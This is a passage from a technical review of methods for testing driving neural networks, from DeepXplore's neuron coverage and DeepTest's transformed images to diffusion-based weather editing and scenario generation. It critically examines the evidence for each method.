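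For each network, DeepXplore started from 2,000 test images and changed only the lighting:

| Driving network | Neurons | Images that caused disagreement | Time to reach 100% neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | 1,560 | 1,720 | 11.7 s |
| DAVE-norminit | 1,560 | 1,866 | 12.3 s |
| DAVE-dropout | 844 | 1,930 | 9.8 s |

The times come from a separate experiment with 12 starting images. It left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. The first disagreement took about half a second to find on a laptop.

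In the paper's opening example, a DAVE-2 network correctly steers left for one image but steers right, towards the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of it. The test was open-loop, meaning that the network processed a still image and no car moved, though Pei and colleagues describe the result as a crash.

It is also unclear how many of the disagreements matter. The objective is written for networks that choose between classes, but a steering network outputs an angle, and the paper doesn't define how far apart two angles must be to count as a disagreement. A difference of one degree on a wide road may be harmless. The paper's accuracy figures for the driving networks, 99.91% to 99.96%, don't resolve this, because they are 1 minus the mean squared error, not the share of images for which the network steered correctly. If the angles are in radians, these figures correspond to a typical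 error of one to two degrees.

With the same number of inputs, DeepXplore reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than random test inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial inputs, which contain changes too small for people to notice that fool a network. The paper's only evidence on whether the extra coverage helps to find faults is a small experiment with handwritten digits. In three runs, switching on the neuron term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and lowered the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%.

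Pei and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because the images became more diverse. However, they measured diversity by how much each image differed from its starting image. A set of heavily darkened images that all looked almost the same would therefore score well.

They also used the images for retraining, again only with digits. They added 100 images, labelled by a majority vote of the networks, to the 60,000 in the training set and trained for five more passes through the data. Accuracy was 1% to 3% higher than after retraining on random or adversarial images. The networks had already classified at least 98.3% of the ordinary test digits correctly, so they can't have improved by 3 percentage points on that test. Some of the gap may exist because retraining on the other two kinds of image made the networks worse.

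### Errors that all the networks share

If every network steers towards the guardrail, DeepXplore finds no disagreement to report. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but don't consider it significant in practice, because developers build and train most networks independently.

DeepXplore compared three driving networks that were not very independent, because they had similar designs and the same training images. If those images never show a flooded road, none of the three networks has learned to steer on one. Comparing their outputs misses errors common to all three, so shared errors weaken the comparison just as they weaken redundant sensors.

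A shared error can also make a correct network look faulty. Suppose all three networks are wrong about the starting image, and a change in brightness makes one of them right. DeepXplore then reports a disagreement, with the correct network as the outlier. The majority vote gives the image the wrong label, and retraining on the mislabeled image reinforces the mistake.

The search can also fail when the networks are too similar. Pei and colleagues compared a digit network with slightly altered copies of itself. When the training sets differed by a single image, DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. It needed an average of 616 steps when they differed by 100 images and 257 when they differed by 10,000. When the copy had one extra filter per layer, DeepXplore needed only 70. A developer who compares a network with its previous release may therefore find few disagreements, even if the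 two share many faults.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

There is some reason to think that neuron coverage measures something useful. In one of the digit networks, Pei and colleagues found that each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common, while images of different digits had only 46 in common. A more varied set of images should therefore activate more neurons.

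Neuron coverage differs from code coverage in how it relates to faults. A faulty line of code does no harm until it runs, so a test that runs it has at least a chance of revealing the fault. But a network can fail because a neuron stays *inactive*. For example, a neuron might become active when an image contains a pedestrian, although real neurons rarely correspond so neatly to one kind of object. One daytime image of a pedestrian would be enough to cover this neuron. If it then stayed inactive for a pedestrian at night, the network might miss that person, but the coverage would not change.

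Neuron coverage can also reach 100% with only a few inputs from the training data, according to *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring coverage close to 100%, and that further tests still reveal new failures after that. Pei and colleagues, by contrast, covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of their driving networks' neurons with ten random images. They used a threshold of 0.75 in that experiment, which may explain much of the difference.

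Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, show that neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Their test images covered 78% of the neurons in a DAVE-2 network at a threshold of 0, 13% at 0.2 and 0.7% at 0.75. The number of neurons also depends on how they are counted. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues count 82,669 in a network for which Pei and colleagues count at most 1,560, presumably because they count a filter separately at every position in the image, while Pei and colleagues count it once.

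Harel-Canada and colleagues investigated whether higher neuron coverage improves tests. They took two standard adversarial attacks, which alter images to fool a network, and added a term that rewards evenly spread activity within a layer. This term tends to raise neuron coverage. By varying its weight and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They tested eight networks, including two versions of DAVE-2. For the steering networks, they divided the steering angles into two-degree intervals and treated each as a class.

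They then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of a test set, with 64 results for each. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7:

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the outputs are spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

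Both strong correlations in the first row come from the same digit network. For the driving networks, the correlation between coverage and fooled answers ranged from −0.45 to 0.30.

The design of the experiment explains part of this result. The coverage term competes with the attack, so giving it more weight makes the search less effective at fooling the network. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the term, 53% of the time with a weight of 1, and 35% of the time with the largest weight. This is good evidence against making coverage the goal of a search, as DeepXplore does and DeepTest does with its altered road images. It is weaker evidence about test sets collected in other ways, where coverage and finding faults don't have to compete. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't claim that neuron coverage is useless.

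In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues generated tests with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, and retrained networks on them. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), higher coverage did not lead to better networks, and DeepHunter was less effective than an ordinary gradient-based attack. So the doubts about coverage don't depend on the term that Harel-Canada's group added.

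### Stricter ways to count

If a few inputs can reach 100%, one remedy is to demand more of each neuron. *DeepGauge* (2018) introduced several such criteria. Take a neuron whose output stays between 0 and 10 on the training data:

- *k-multisection neuron coverage* divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. With k at 10, outputs of 0.5 and 9.5 cover two of the ten.
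- *Neuron boundary coverage* looks for outputs outside the range, such as −1 or 12. *Strong neuron activation coverage* looks only for those above it.
- *Top-k neuron coverage* counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

Sun and colleagues borrowed an idea from aviation software, where tests must show that each condition can change a decision by itself. Their sign-sign coverage requires two inputs for each pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Between those inputs, the first neuron must be the only one in its layer to switch on or off, and the second neuron must switch too. In the small network above, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) reached 100% neuron coverage, but they cover none of the nine pairs of neurons across the two layers because all three neurons in the first layer switch. The inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover two pairs.

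These criteria are much harder to satisfy, but that doesn't make them better at finding faults. As evidence for its criteria, *DeepGauge* reports that adversarial images, made with four attack methods for five networks, clearly raised its coverage measures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) explains such results differently. Adversarial images occur throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images are very sparse in it. A search built to fool the network will therefore succeed almost anywhere in that space, so the faults it finds are due to the attack rather than to high coverage.

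### Surprise, importance and loss

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input is for the network, using the distance between the neuron outputs for a test image and those for the training images. A network trained in daylight would probably produce an unusual pattern for a road at night. The measure needs no label for the new image, so a developer with a million unlabelled photographs could use it to decide which to have labelled first. But the network can get an unusual image right and still make an error on a familiar-looking one. A related criterion, *surprise coverage*, measures how much of the range of distances a test set covers.

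Other methods try to pick out the neurons that matter. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) judge the variety of a test set by the parts of the network most important for its decisions. In *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) add small disturbances to an image and calculate how much each neuron contributes to the change in the network's error. They then search for images that activate as many of the high-contributing neurons as possible. They report finding about 1.2 times as many errors from adversarial inputs as the best earlier methods, and about five times as many from corrupted training data.

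Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, start from a difference between programs and networks. When a programmer fixes a bug that a test has revealed, the program normally gets better. A network has to be retrained, which may or may not help, as the experiments with the taxiing aircraft showed. They therefore value a test by how much it is likely to help in retraining, and their method, robustness-oriented testing, combines the two steps:

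1. Take labelled images and search close to each one for a version with a high loss, which is a number for how wrong the network's answer is.
2. Retrain the network with these images added.
3. Measure its accuracy on a separate set of adversarial images, and repeat until it meets the developer's requirement or the budget runs out.

To judge whether a search has gone far enough, they estimate how much the loss could still rise by multiplying the size of the gradient by the radius of the permitted neighbourhood. If the gradient's size is 0.5 and the radius is 0.1, for example, the loss could rise by about another 0.05. An estimate near zero suggests that the search has found the worst image nearby.

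Wang and colleagues report that this raised robustness by 67.02% on average, and that the improvement was 50.65% higher than with DeepGini, an earlier method. They define robustness as accuracy under adversarial attack, so the networks were trained on images much like the ones used to test them. This is a sensible way to prepare a network for attacks, but it doesn't show that the network would also steer better in fog. The method also needs a label for every starting image, so it loses the main attraction of DeepXplore.

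### Coverage criteria in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to propose new criteria, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys those published up to 2024. One of the most prominent is Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023 to address the weaknesses of thresholds. NLC uses neurons' exact outputs. For a single neuron, it is the variance of the output across the test set. For a layer, it also accounts for how different neurons' outputs vary together.

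Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC can fall when a developer adds tests. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10, the variance of the outputs is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set.

Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the value. But then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs 10 and −10 come first, NLC leaves out 5 and −5 and stays at 100. If 5 and −5 come first, it rises to 25 and then to 62.5. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Plain neuron coverage has none of these problems, since a covered neuron stays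 covered and the total can't exceed 100%.

Adversarial inputs raise coverage, but any new input might do the same. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares inputs that cause errors with inputs that merely contain noise, a comparison missing from the early evidence. Across seven criteria and five transformer-based language models, the error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. Using coverage to guide the search produced slightly more adversarial inputs, a gain reported as 4.56% in the paper's abstract and 3.35% in its introduction.

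Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 configurations it reflected how widely the inputs were distributed, and in 30 of 33 it reflected how many categories they came from. The networks tested were language models, so the numbers may differ for driving networks. It is also unclear why a tester should count neurons in a large network when there are more direct ways to measure how varied a set of images is.

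Input domain coverage, one of the newer criteria that Kim and colleagues describe, takes this more direct approach. It uses a separate network to reduce each input to a short list of features, and checks which combinations of features the tests contain. It does not use the internals of the network under test, and Kim and colleagues note that it correlates strongly with fault detection.

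## DeepTest: transformed images and expected steering

DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task, and it misses the errors they share. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest to test a single steering network. It takes a road image and the steering angle a human driver chose there, adds rain or tilts the picture, and checks whether the network's angle is close to the driver's. These changes don't alter the road, so the steering angle should stay about the same.

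Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It connects a program's outputs for two related inputs, so a tester can find a mistake without knowing the right output for either. For example, sin(−x) must equal −sin(x), so a calculator that gives 0.5 for sin(x) and −0.3 for sin(−x) has a fault, whatever x is.

### How far the steering may deviate

Competent drivers differ by a degree or two, so a relation that required identical angles would report thousands of harmless differences. DeepTest allows a deviation that depends on the network's ordinary error:

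(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

Here θ̂ is the human driver's steering angle for the original image, and θ_t is the network's angle for the altered one. MSE_orig is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's and the driver's angles over the original images. The tester chooses λ (lambda).

Suppose that on four clear-weather images, a network's steering angle differs from the driver's by 1, 1, 3 and 3 degrees. The squares are 1, 1, 9 and 9, so the mean squared error is 5. With λ set to 5, DeepTest allows a squared difference of up to 25, so the network may be up to 5 degrees off. If the driver steered 2 degrees left in one image and the network steers 4 degrees right after rain is added to that image, the network is 6 degrees off and DeepTest reports an error.

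DeepTest compares the network's steering on a transformed image with the driver's steering, rather than with the network's own steering in clear weather. Suppose the driver went straight on, and the network steers 3 degrees left in clear weather and 4 degrees right in rain. The rain changed the steering by 7 degrees, but DeepTest reports no error. Conversely, a network that is already 6 degrees off in clear weather breaks the relation in rain even if the rain makes no difference. DeepTest also needs the driver's angle for every original image, which a car can record automatically.

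### Altering and combining images

| Change | How DeepTest makes it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Adds a constant to every pixel value | 10 to 100 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every pixel value by a constant | 1.2 to 3 |
| Shift | Moves the picture sideways and vertically | 10 to 100 pixels each way |
| Scaling | Enlarges the picture | 1.5 to 6 times |
| Shear | Moves each row sideways, in proportion to its height in the picture | 0.1 to 1 pixel per row |
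| Rotation | Turns the picture | 3 to 30 degrees |
| Blur | Smooths each pixel using its neighbours | Four kinds of filter |
| Fog and rain | Combines several Photoshop filters | Not listed |

Shifts, scaling, shear and rotation are affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight. They move the pixel at (x, y) to (ax + by + c, dx + ey + f), where the six constants determine the kind of change. For a rotation by an angle q, the new position is (x·cos q − y·sin q, x·sin q + y·cos q). Tian and colleagues use these transformations to imitate a different camera angle or a moving object. All the brightness and contrast settings made the picture lighter, so the experiments did not cover dusk.

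Different changes tend to activate different neurons. DeepTest therefore combines them to raise neuron coverage. There are too many combinations to try them all, so it uses a greedy search, which keeps whatever has helped so far:

1. Put the original images on a stack and take the top one.
2. Pick two changes with random settings and apply both. If a change has already raised coverage for this image, use it as one of the two. Otherwise, pick both at random.
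3. If the new picture raises coverage, save it as a test, put it on the stack, and mark both changes for reuse in step 2. If not, count a failed attempt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been too many failures, then take the next image from the stack. Stop when the stack is empty.

The greedy search raises coverage. In the image-reading part of one network, 100 original images activated 46% of the neurons. Adding images with one change each, for 7,000 images in all, raised this to 75%, while the greedy search reached 88% with 254 images. But because each new image goes back on the stack, changes can accumulate. The search might rotate an image by 20 degrees and later rotate the result by another 20, and DeepTest would still treat the driver's original steering angle as correct.

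To justify the search, Tian and colleagues examined whether coverage is related to steering. The correlation between an image's neuron coverage and the network's steering angle was 0.78 for one network, but only −0.10 and −0.11 for the other two. All three correlations are statistically significant, but with enough images even a tiny correlation would be. Testers also want to find steering errors, and a correlation with steering angle doesn't show that coverage is related to errors.

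### Errors in three steering networks

The three networks came second, third and sixth in a steering contest run by Udacity. Rambo, the runner-up, merges three smaller networks and works on the differences between consecutive images. Chauffeur takes the previous 100 images into account. Epoch judges each image by itself, and Tian and colleagues had to train it themselves because no trained version was public. With λ at 5, DeepTest reported these errors:

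| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 |
| Shift | 21 | 35 | 0 |
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 |
| Rotation, scaling or shear | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Greedy search | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Rambo's errors in fog make up 65% of the 6,339 total. Tian and colleagues don't explain why it does so badly there. One possible reason is that fog lowers the contrast, which reduces the differences between consecutive images that Rambo uses.

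The table is a poor guide to which network is best. The steering angles are scaled so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, the largest angle in the data, and the mean squared errors are 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch. With λ at 5, Rambo can be off by 12.5 degrees before the test counts an error, Chauffeur by 13.7 and Epoch by 17.7. Epoch has the fewest reported errors partly because it is the least accurate to begin with and so gets the most lenient test.

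It is also unclear how much the greedy search contributed. Tian and colleagues don't compare it with random combinations of the same changes, so the 820 errors it found may be due to heavier distortion rather than to coverage.

They then added fog and rain to the images of one recording and retrained Epoch on a random 66% of the results, together with the original training data. On the remaining 34%, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. On the unaltered versions of the same images, it fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

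This evidence is weaker than it looks because consecutive frames of a recording are nearly identical, so a random split puts a close neighbour of almost every test image into the training set. The same filters also produced the fog and rain in both sets. The experiment shows that a network can learn to handle Photoshop fog on a familiar road. Driving in real fog on a new road would be a much harder test.

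### Missed errors against false alarms

The number of reported errors depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Deviation allowed for Chauffeur | Simple changes | Rain | Fog | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 8.7° | 6,778 | 2,650 | 6,503 | 1,026 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

With λ at 1, many reported errors are not caused by the change to the image. If a network's ordinary errors follow a bell curve around zero, 32% of unaltered images already break the relation. The share falls to 2.5% at λ = 5 and 0.16% at λ = 10, but a high λ also misses real errors. With λ at 5, Chauffeur would pass even when its steering was wrong by 13 degrees, which may be enough to send a car off the road.

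Tian and colleagues looked through the 6,339 errors reported at λ = 5 and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms. The share was higher for simple changes (8%) and for the greedy search (6%). They were judging their own tool, and they did not estimate how many errors it missed.

DeepTest applies a second threshold, ε (epsilon), to the simple changes. A large rotation may change the correct steering, so DeepTest ignores any setting at which the network's mean squared error differs from its error on the original images by more than ε. The table uses ε = 0.03. At λ = 5, the simple changes produce 95 reports when ε is 0.01 and 641 when ε is 0.05.

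I find this filter hard to defend. A network that can't cope with slightly rotated images has a high error on them, so the filter discards the settings at which the network performs worst. Rambo's zero for shifted images may mean that it handles them well, or so badly that DeepTest ignored them. The filter doesn't apply to fog, rain or the greedy search. If it did, DeepTest would have thrown out Epoch's results in fog, where its error was 0.18 instead of 0.10.

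### When the steering should change

The relation assumes that transforming an image doesn't change the correct steering angle, which isn't always true. Suppose the whole picture shifts 50 pixels to the right. If the shift comes from a misaligned camera, the car is still pointing along its lane and should steer as before. But a car that has turned slightly to the left records much the same picture, and it should steer back to the right. A network that steers from single images can't distinguish the two cases, so DeepTest may report an error when the network's response is reasonable.

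Weather can also change the right action. On a slippery road, a careful driver slows down and may need a different steering angle for the same bend.

Even a real error may be harmless if it is brief. At 15 m/s and ten images per second, the car travels 1.5 metres before it can use the next image to correct the error. DeepTest's tests are open-loop, so they can't show whether it does.

### DeepRoad: weather from a generative network

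DeepTest simulates rain by drawing lines over the picture, and its fog looks like a dimmed picture mixed with smoke. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object in *DeepRoad* that real rain also wets the camera and blurs the view. If a network fails on one of DeepTest's pictures, it may be because the picture is unrealistic.

They generated weather with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes pictures and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They trained it on sunny Udacity footage and 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube. The training didn't require matching frames of the same road in different weather. The system learns to encode sunny and snowy pictures in a shared internal form, which it can decode into either kind. To add snow, it encodes a sunny picture and decodes it as a snowy one.

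DeepRoad compares the network's angle for the generated picture with its angle for the original, so it doesn't need the human driver's angle. It counts the images for which the two differ by more than a fixed limit:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
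| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the Udacity contest, so accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of consistency on the transformed ones. Autumn's results in rain are odd, because every deviation above 10 degrees was also above 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it does not use earlier images. But Autumn also works on optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. If the generated rain flickers between frames, it could disrupt this motion in a way that real rain would not.

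DeepRoad judged its generated pictures only by eye, printing some next to the YouTube frames. They look better than DeepTest's, but nobody measured how often the GAN bent the road or removed a lane marking.

### Lidar and complete driving systems

Metamorphic relations also work for lidar, which records the surroundings as a cloud of points in space. *LiRTest* applies weather effects and affine transformations to these clouds. A tester who rotates the whole cloud by 10 degrees can expect every detected car to rotate by 10 degrees as well.

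*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses 31 kinds of change to lidar data, some based on how light scatters and others on rough approximations. One approximation models fog by making the signal decay exponentially with distance, so fog that leaves half the signal at 30 metres leaves a quarter at 60.

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, tested the value of their simulated data in real conditions, a check that DeepTest lacks. They added simulated fog to clear-weather recordings and trained detectors on the result, which significantly improved detection in real fog. This is good evidence that the simulated fog resembles real fog in ways that affect detection.

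Smaller disturbances are harder to calibrate. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) adds or removes some of an obstacle's points to imitate a different colour, but the researchers could not determine how many points a real colour change removes. They also traced the effects beyond the detector, to the predicted paths of other road users and to a simulated car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) ran a metamorphic test on Apollo's camera software in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* and found that it detected obstacles inconsistently when they changed the brightness of parts of the scene.

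### How valid are newer generated images?

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, can follow instructions such as "make it a desert". Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, used them to alter a simulated car's camera images as it drives. They left out snow and rain because reduced grip on the road might change what the car should do.

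A second network marks the road in the original and the altered picture, and the method rejects the new picture if the two road shapes differ too much. The rejection rate depended on how the diffusion model worked:

| Method | Pictures rejected | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the whole picture by instruction | 48% | 411 |
| Keep the road, repaint the rest | Under 1% | 97 |
| Repaint, then refine the whole picture | 12% | 92 |

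The failures are collisions and lane departures, totaled across four steering systems. More than two thirds come from instruction-based editing, the method people rated least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the systems, so a high failure count alone does not show that a test is good.

They also had people judge whether each of 108 pairs of pictures showed the same road. People agreed on 87 pairs. The automatic check had accepted 51 of these, but 3 (6%) showed different roads. It had rejected the other 36, although 16 showed the same road. Retraining on the altered pictures reduced failures by 35% on average in the simulator's own weather and lighting. This test of retraining is fairer than DeepTest's because the diffusion model did not generate the test conditions.

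In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) tested whether broken metamorphic relations predict crashes in a simulator. Only 44 of DeepRoad's 294 alarms (15%) preceded a crash, compared with 141 of 213 (66%) when a diffusion model generated the snow. DeepRoad's alarms caught 44 of the 196 crashes, and those from the diffusion model's images caught 141.

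The diffusion method caught far more of the crashes than DeepRoad did, but much of its gain in precision comes from the choice of samples. It was tested on only 480 crash-free cases and raised a false alarm in 15% of them, while DeepRoad was tested on 3,901 and raised one in 6%. On 3,901 cases, the diffusion method would have raised 585 false alarms at its 15% rate, and only 19% of its alarms would have preceded a crash.

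Other relations require the car to change its behaviour. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to derive such relations from German and Californian traffic rules. For example, the car should slow down if a red light appears at a junction. Some relations hold only in certain situations, since a car doing 40 km/h need not slow down for a 50 km/h sign. The system therefore looks for a recording that fits the rule, uses a diffusion model to add the object or the weather, and turns the resulting image into a short video.

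Only 41% of the German tests and 48% of the Californian ones passed the automatic validity checks. Image editing was the main obstacle, because the requested change was visible in only about half the pictures. Relations written by experts did not solve this, since 50% of their German tests and 39% of their Californian ones were valid.

Liang and colleagues then showed 118 of the valid tests to 15 licensed drivers, who gave them an average of 3.6 out of 5 for realism. The drivers also judged whether the car's response was reasonable:

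| | Drivers objected | Drivers did not object |
|---|---|---|
| Relation broken | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation kept | 19.0% | 36.9% |

A third of the reported violations were therefore false alarms by the drivers' standard, and the relations missed 39% of the responses the drivers objected to. In one missed case, the car slowed down for an added red light, as the relation required, but the drivers expected it to stop. In one false alarm, the car kept its speed in added snow, and the drivers thought the road looked safe enough. The drivers also often disagreed with each other, so part of the mismatch arises because there is no single right answer.

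## Generating driving scenarios

DeepTest and its successors change the camera images but not the traffic. Many of a planner's hardest problems come from other road users, so testers also vary how they move. They describe each case as a scenario, which covers a road, the road users on it and their movements over a short time.

### One cut-in at four levels

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes three levels of scenario because engineers have conflicting needs. Functional scenarios use plain language for experts who discuss hazards, logical scenarios give ranges of values for people who write technical requirements, and concrete scenarios give a simulator one exact value for every parameter. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fourth level that came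 later, the abstract scenario. It states formal conditions that the traffic has to meet, but not how the traffic comes to meet them.

| Level | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car in the left lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane and brakes |
| Abstract | The other car starts one lane to the left of the ego vehicle and ends in the ego vehicle's lane, 10 to 55 m ahead of it |
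| Logical | Ego speed 21–30 m/s, other car's speed 21–30 m/s, gap 10–55 m, sideways speed 0.2–2 m/s, braking after the cut-in 0–9 m/s² |
| Concrete | 30 m/s, 30 m/s, 40 m, 1 m/s, 8 m/s² |

The abstract version includes cases where the other car first overtakes the ego vehicle and cases where it was ahead all along. The logical version fixes the sequence of events and leaves only the numerical values unspecified. The concrete version is the difficult but avoidable cut-in from the discussion of RSS.

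Even a concrete scenario doesn't determine what will happen, because the ego vehicle's software controls how it responds. If it slows down as soon as the other car drifts towards its lane, the gap at the cut-in may be 50 metres instead of 40. Neurohr and colleagues therefore distinguish the starting conditions that a tester specifies before a run from the sequence of positions that the run produces. A tester who wants to know how the system handles a 40-metre cut-in has to check that the gap in the run was 40 metres.

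With ten values for each of the five parameters, the logical scenario yields 100,000 concrete ones. If each lasts 20 seconds and runs in real time, one simulator would need 23 days to run them all. A sixth parameter, such as the wetness of the road, also with ten values, would raise that to 231 days, and this covers only one kind of cut-in on one stretch of road.

Many of these runs are also uninteresting. In 55% of them the other car is at least as fast as the ego vehicle, which is often harmless unless the other car brakes. The original definition of a logical scenario allows conditions between parameters, such as "the other car is slower". According to Neurohr and colleagues, practitioners overlooked this option, and the common file format for logical scenarios left it out.

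### Scenic and OpenSCENARIO DSL

A tester can write a short program that describes a whole set of scenarios instead of listing them one by one. In Scenic, the language VerifAI uses to describe scenes, the program defines a probability distribution over scenarios. For the cut-in, the tester would place the ego vehicle in the right lane and the other car in the left lane, at a distance drawn at random from 10 to 55 metres. The program might also require that the ego vehicle can see the other car, and make the other car change lanes after two seconds. Each time Scenic runs the program, it draws new values and discards any draw that breaks a requirement. This works well when the requirements are loose, but it wastes most of the computation if only one draw in a thousand meets them.

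OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry standard from 2022, describes the result rather than the steps. The cut-in might look like this:

```
do parallel():
    ego.drive()
    other.drive() with:
        lane(left_of: ego, at: start)
        lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
        position([10..55]m, ahead_of: ego, at: end)
```

The description doesn't specify speeds, durations or when the lane change happens. Any traffic that starts and ends as described is an instance of the scenario. This keeps the description short, but someone else has to work out how the cars should drive.

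Researchers disagree about whether Scenic is a declarative or an operational language. Neurohr and colleagues call it declarative, meaning that the user states conditions. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, call it operational because the user has to say how the scenario unfolds. Both descriptions are partly right, since a Scenic program states conditions on a scene but gives the cars instructions.

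RoadLogic is Bartocci and colleagues' open-source tool for turning an OpenSCENARIO DSL description into simulations. It works as follows:

1. Translate the description into an automaton, a diagram of stages connected by conditions. An overtaking manoeuvre has conditions such as "in the lane to the left", "1 to 10 metres ahead" and "back in the same lane, 5 to 10 metres ahead".
2. Divide the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into steps of, say, one second. At each step, every car may change its speed and move over by at most one lane.
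3. Have a logic solver look for a sequence of moves that meets the conditions in order. Further rules forbid collisions, leaving the road and changing lanes twice in quick succession. If no plan of a given length works, the solver adds a time step and tries again.
4. Pass the positions from this rough plan to a motion planner, which drives the simulated cars from one to the next along paths that real cars could follow.
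5. Check the recorded run against the automaton. If it doesn't match the description, discard it and make a new plan.

Bartocci and colleagues tried this on seven descriptions, including car-following, overtaking and avoiding a parked car. They generated ten simulations of each, and all 70 matched their descriptions. Most took minutes to generate. However, the ten simulations of each scenario were very similar, because the solver tends to create a new plan by changing only the last step of the old one.

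They then randomized the starting distances and the limits on the cars' movements before calling the solver. The 50 simulations of each scenario were much more varied, but some no longer matched the description and others ran out of time. The experiments measure how faithful and varied the simulations are, not how many faults they reveal in a driving system. RoadLogic's own motion planner also drove all the cars. If a system under test drives differently, the planned scenario may never occur.

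### Choosing which runs to do

The simplest way to select scenarios is to use the grid of 100,000 runs or a coarser one. A grid takes many runs, and it can miss failures between its points. Our cut-in grid tests gaps of 30 and 35 metres, so it would miss the failure of a planner that is slow to choose between braking and changing lanes only when the gap is between 31 and 34 metres. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work by Mori and colleagues in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than those it included.

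Combinatorial sampling reduces the number of runs by not testing every combination of parameter values. Its most common form requires each value of one parameter to appear at least once with each value of every other parameter. Five parameters with ten values each form ten pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, or 1,000 in all. Each run covers ten of these, so about 100 runs might be enough instead of 100,000. This assumes that failures depend on only two parameters at a time. If a crash needs one exact combination of speed, gap and braking, 100 runs cover at most a tenth of the 1,000 possibilities for those three.

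Testers can also group values that should lead to the same behaviour and test one from each group, or test values just on either side of a boundary, such as the RSS safe gap. Menzel and colleagues consider these methods systematic but object that they provide no meaningful measure of how much has been tested.

An evolutionary search uses the results of earlier runs. It needs a danger score, which might be the robustness value of a requirement or the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The search then breeds dangerous scenarios:

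1. Run a batch of random cut-ins and score each one.
2. Keep the most dangerous ones as parents.
3. Create new scenarios by taking some parameter values from one parent and the rest from another, and change a few values slightly.
4. Run and score the new scenarios, then return to step 2.

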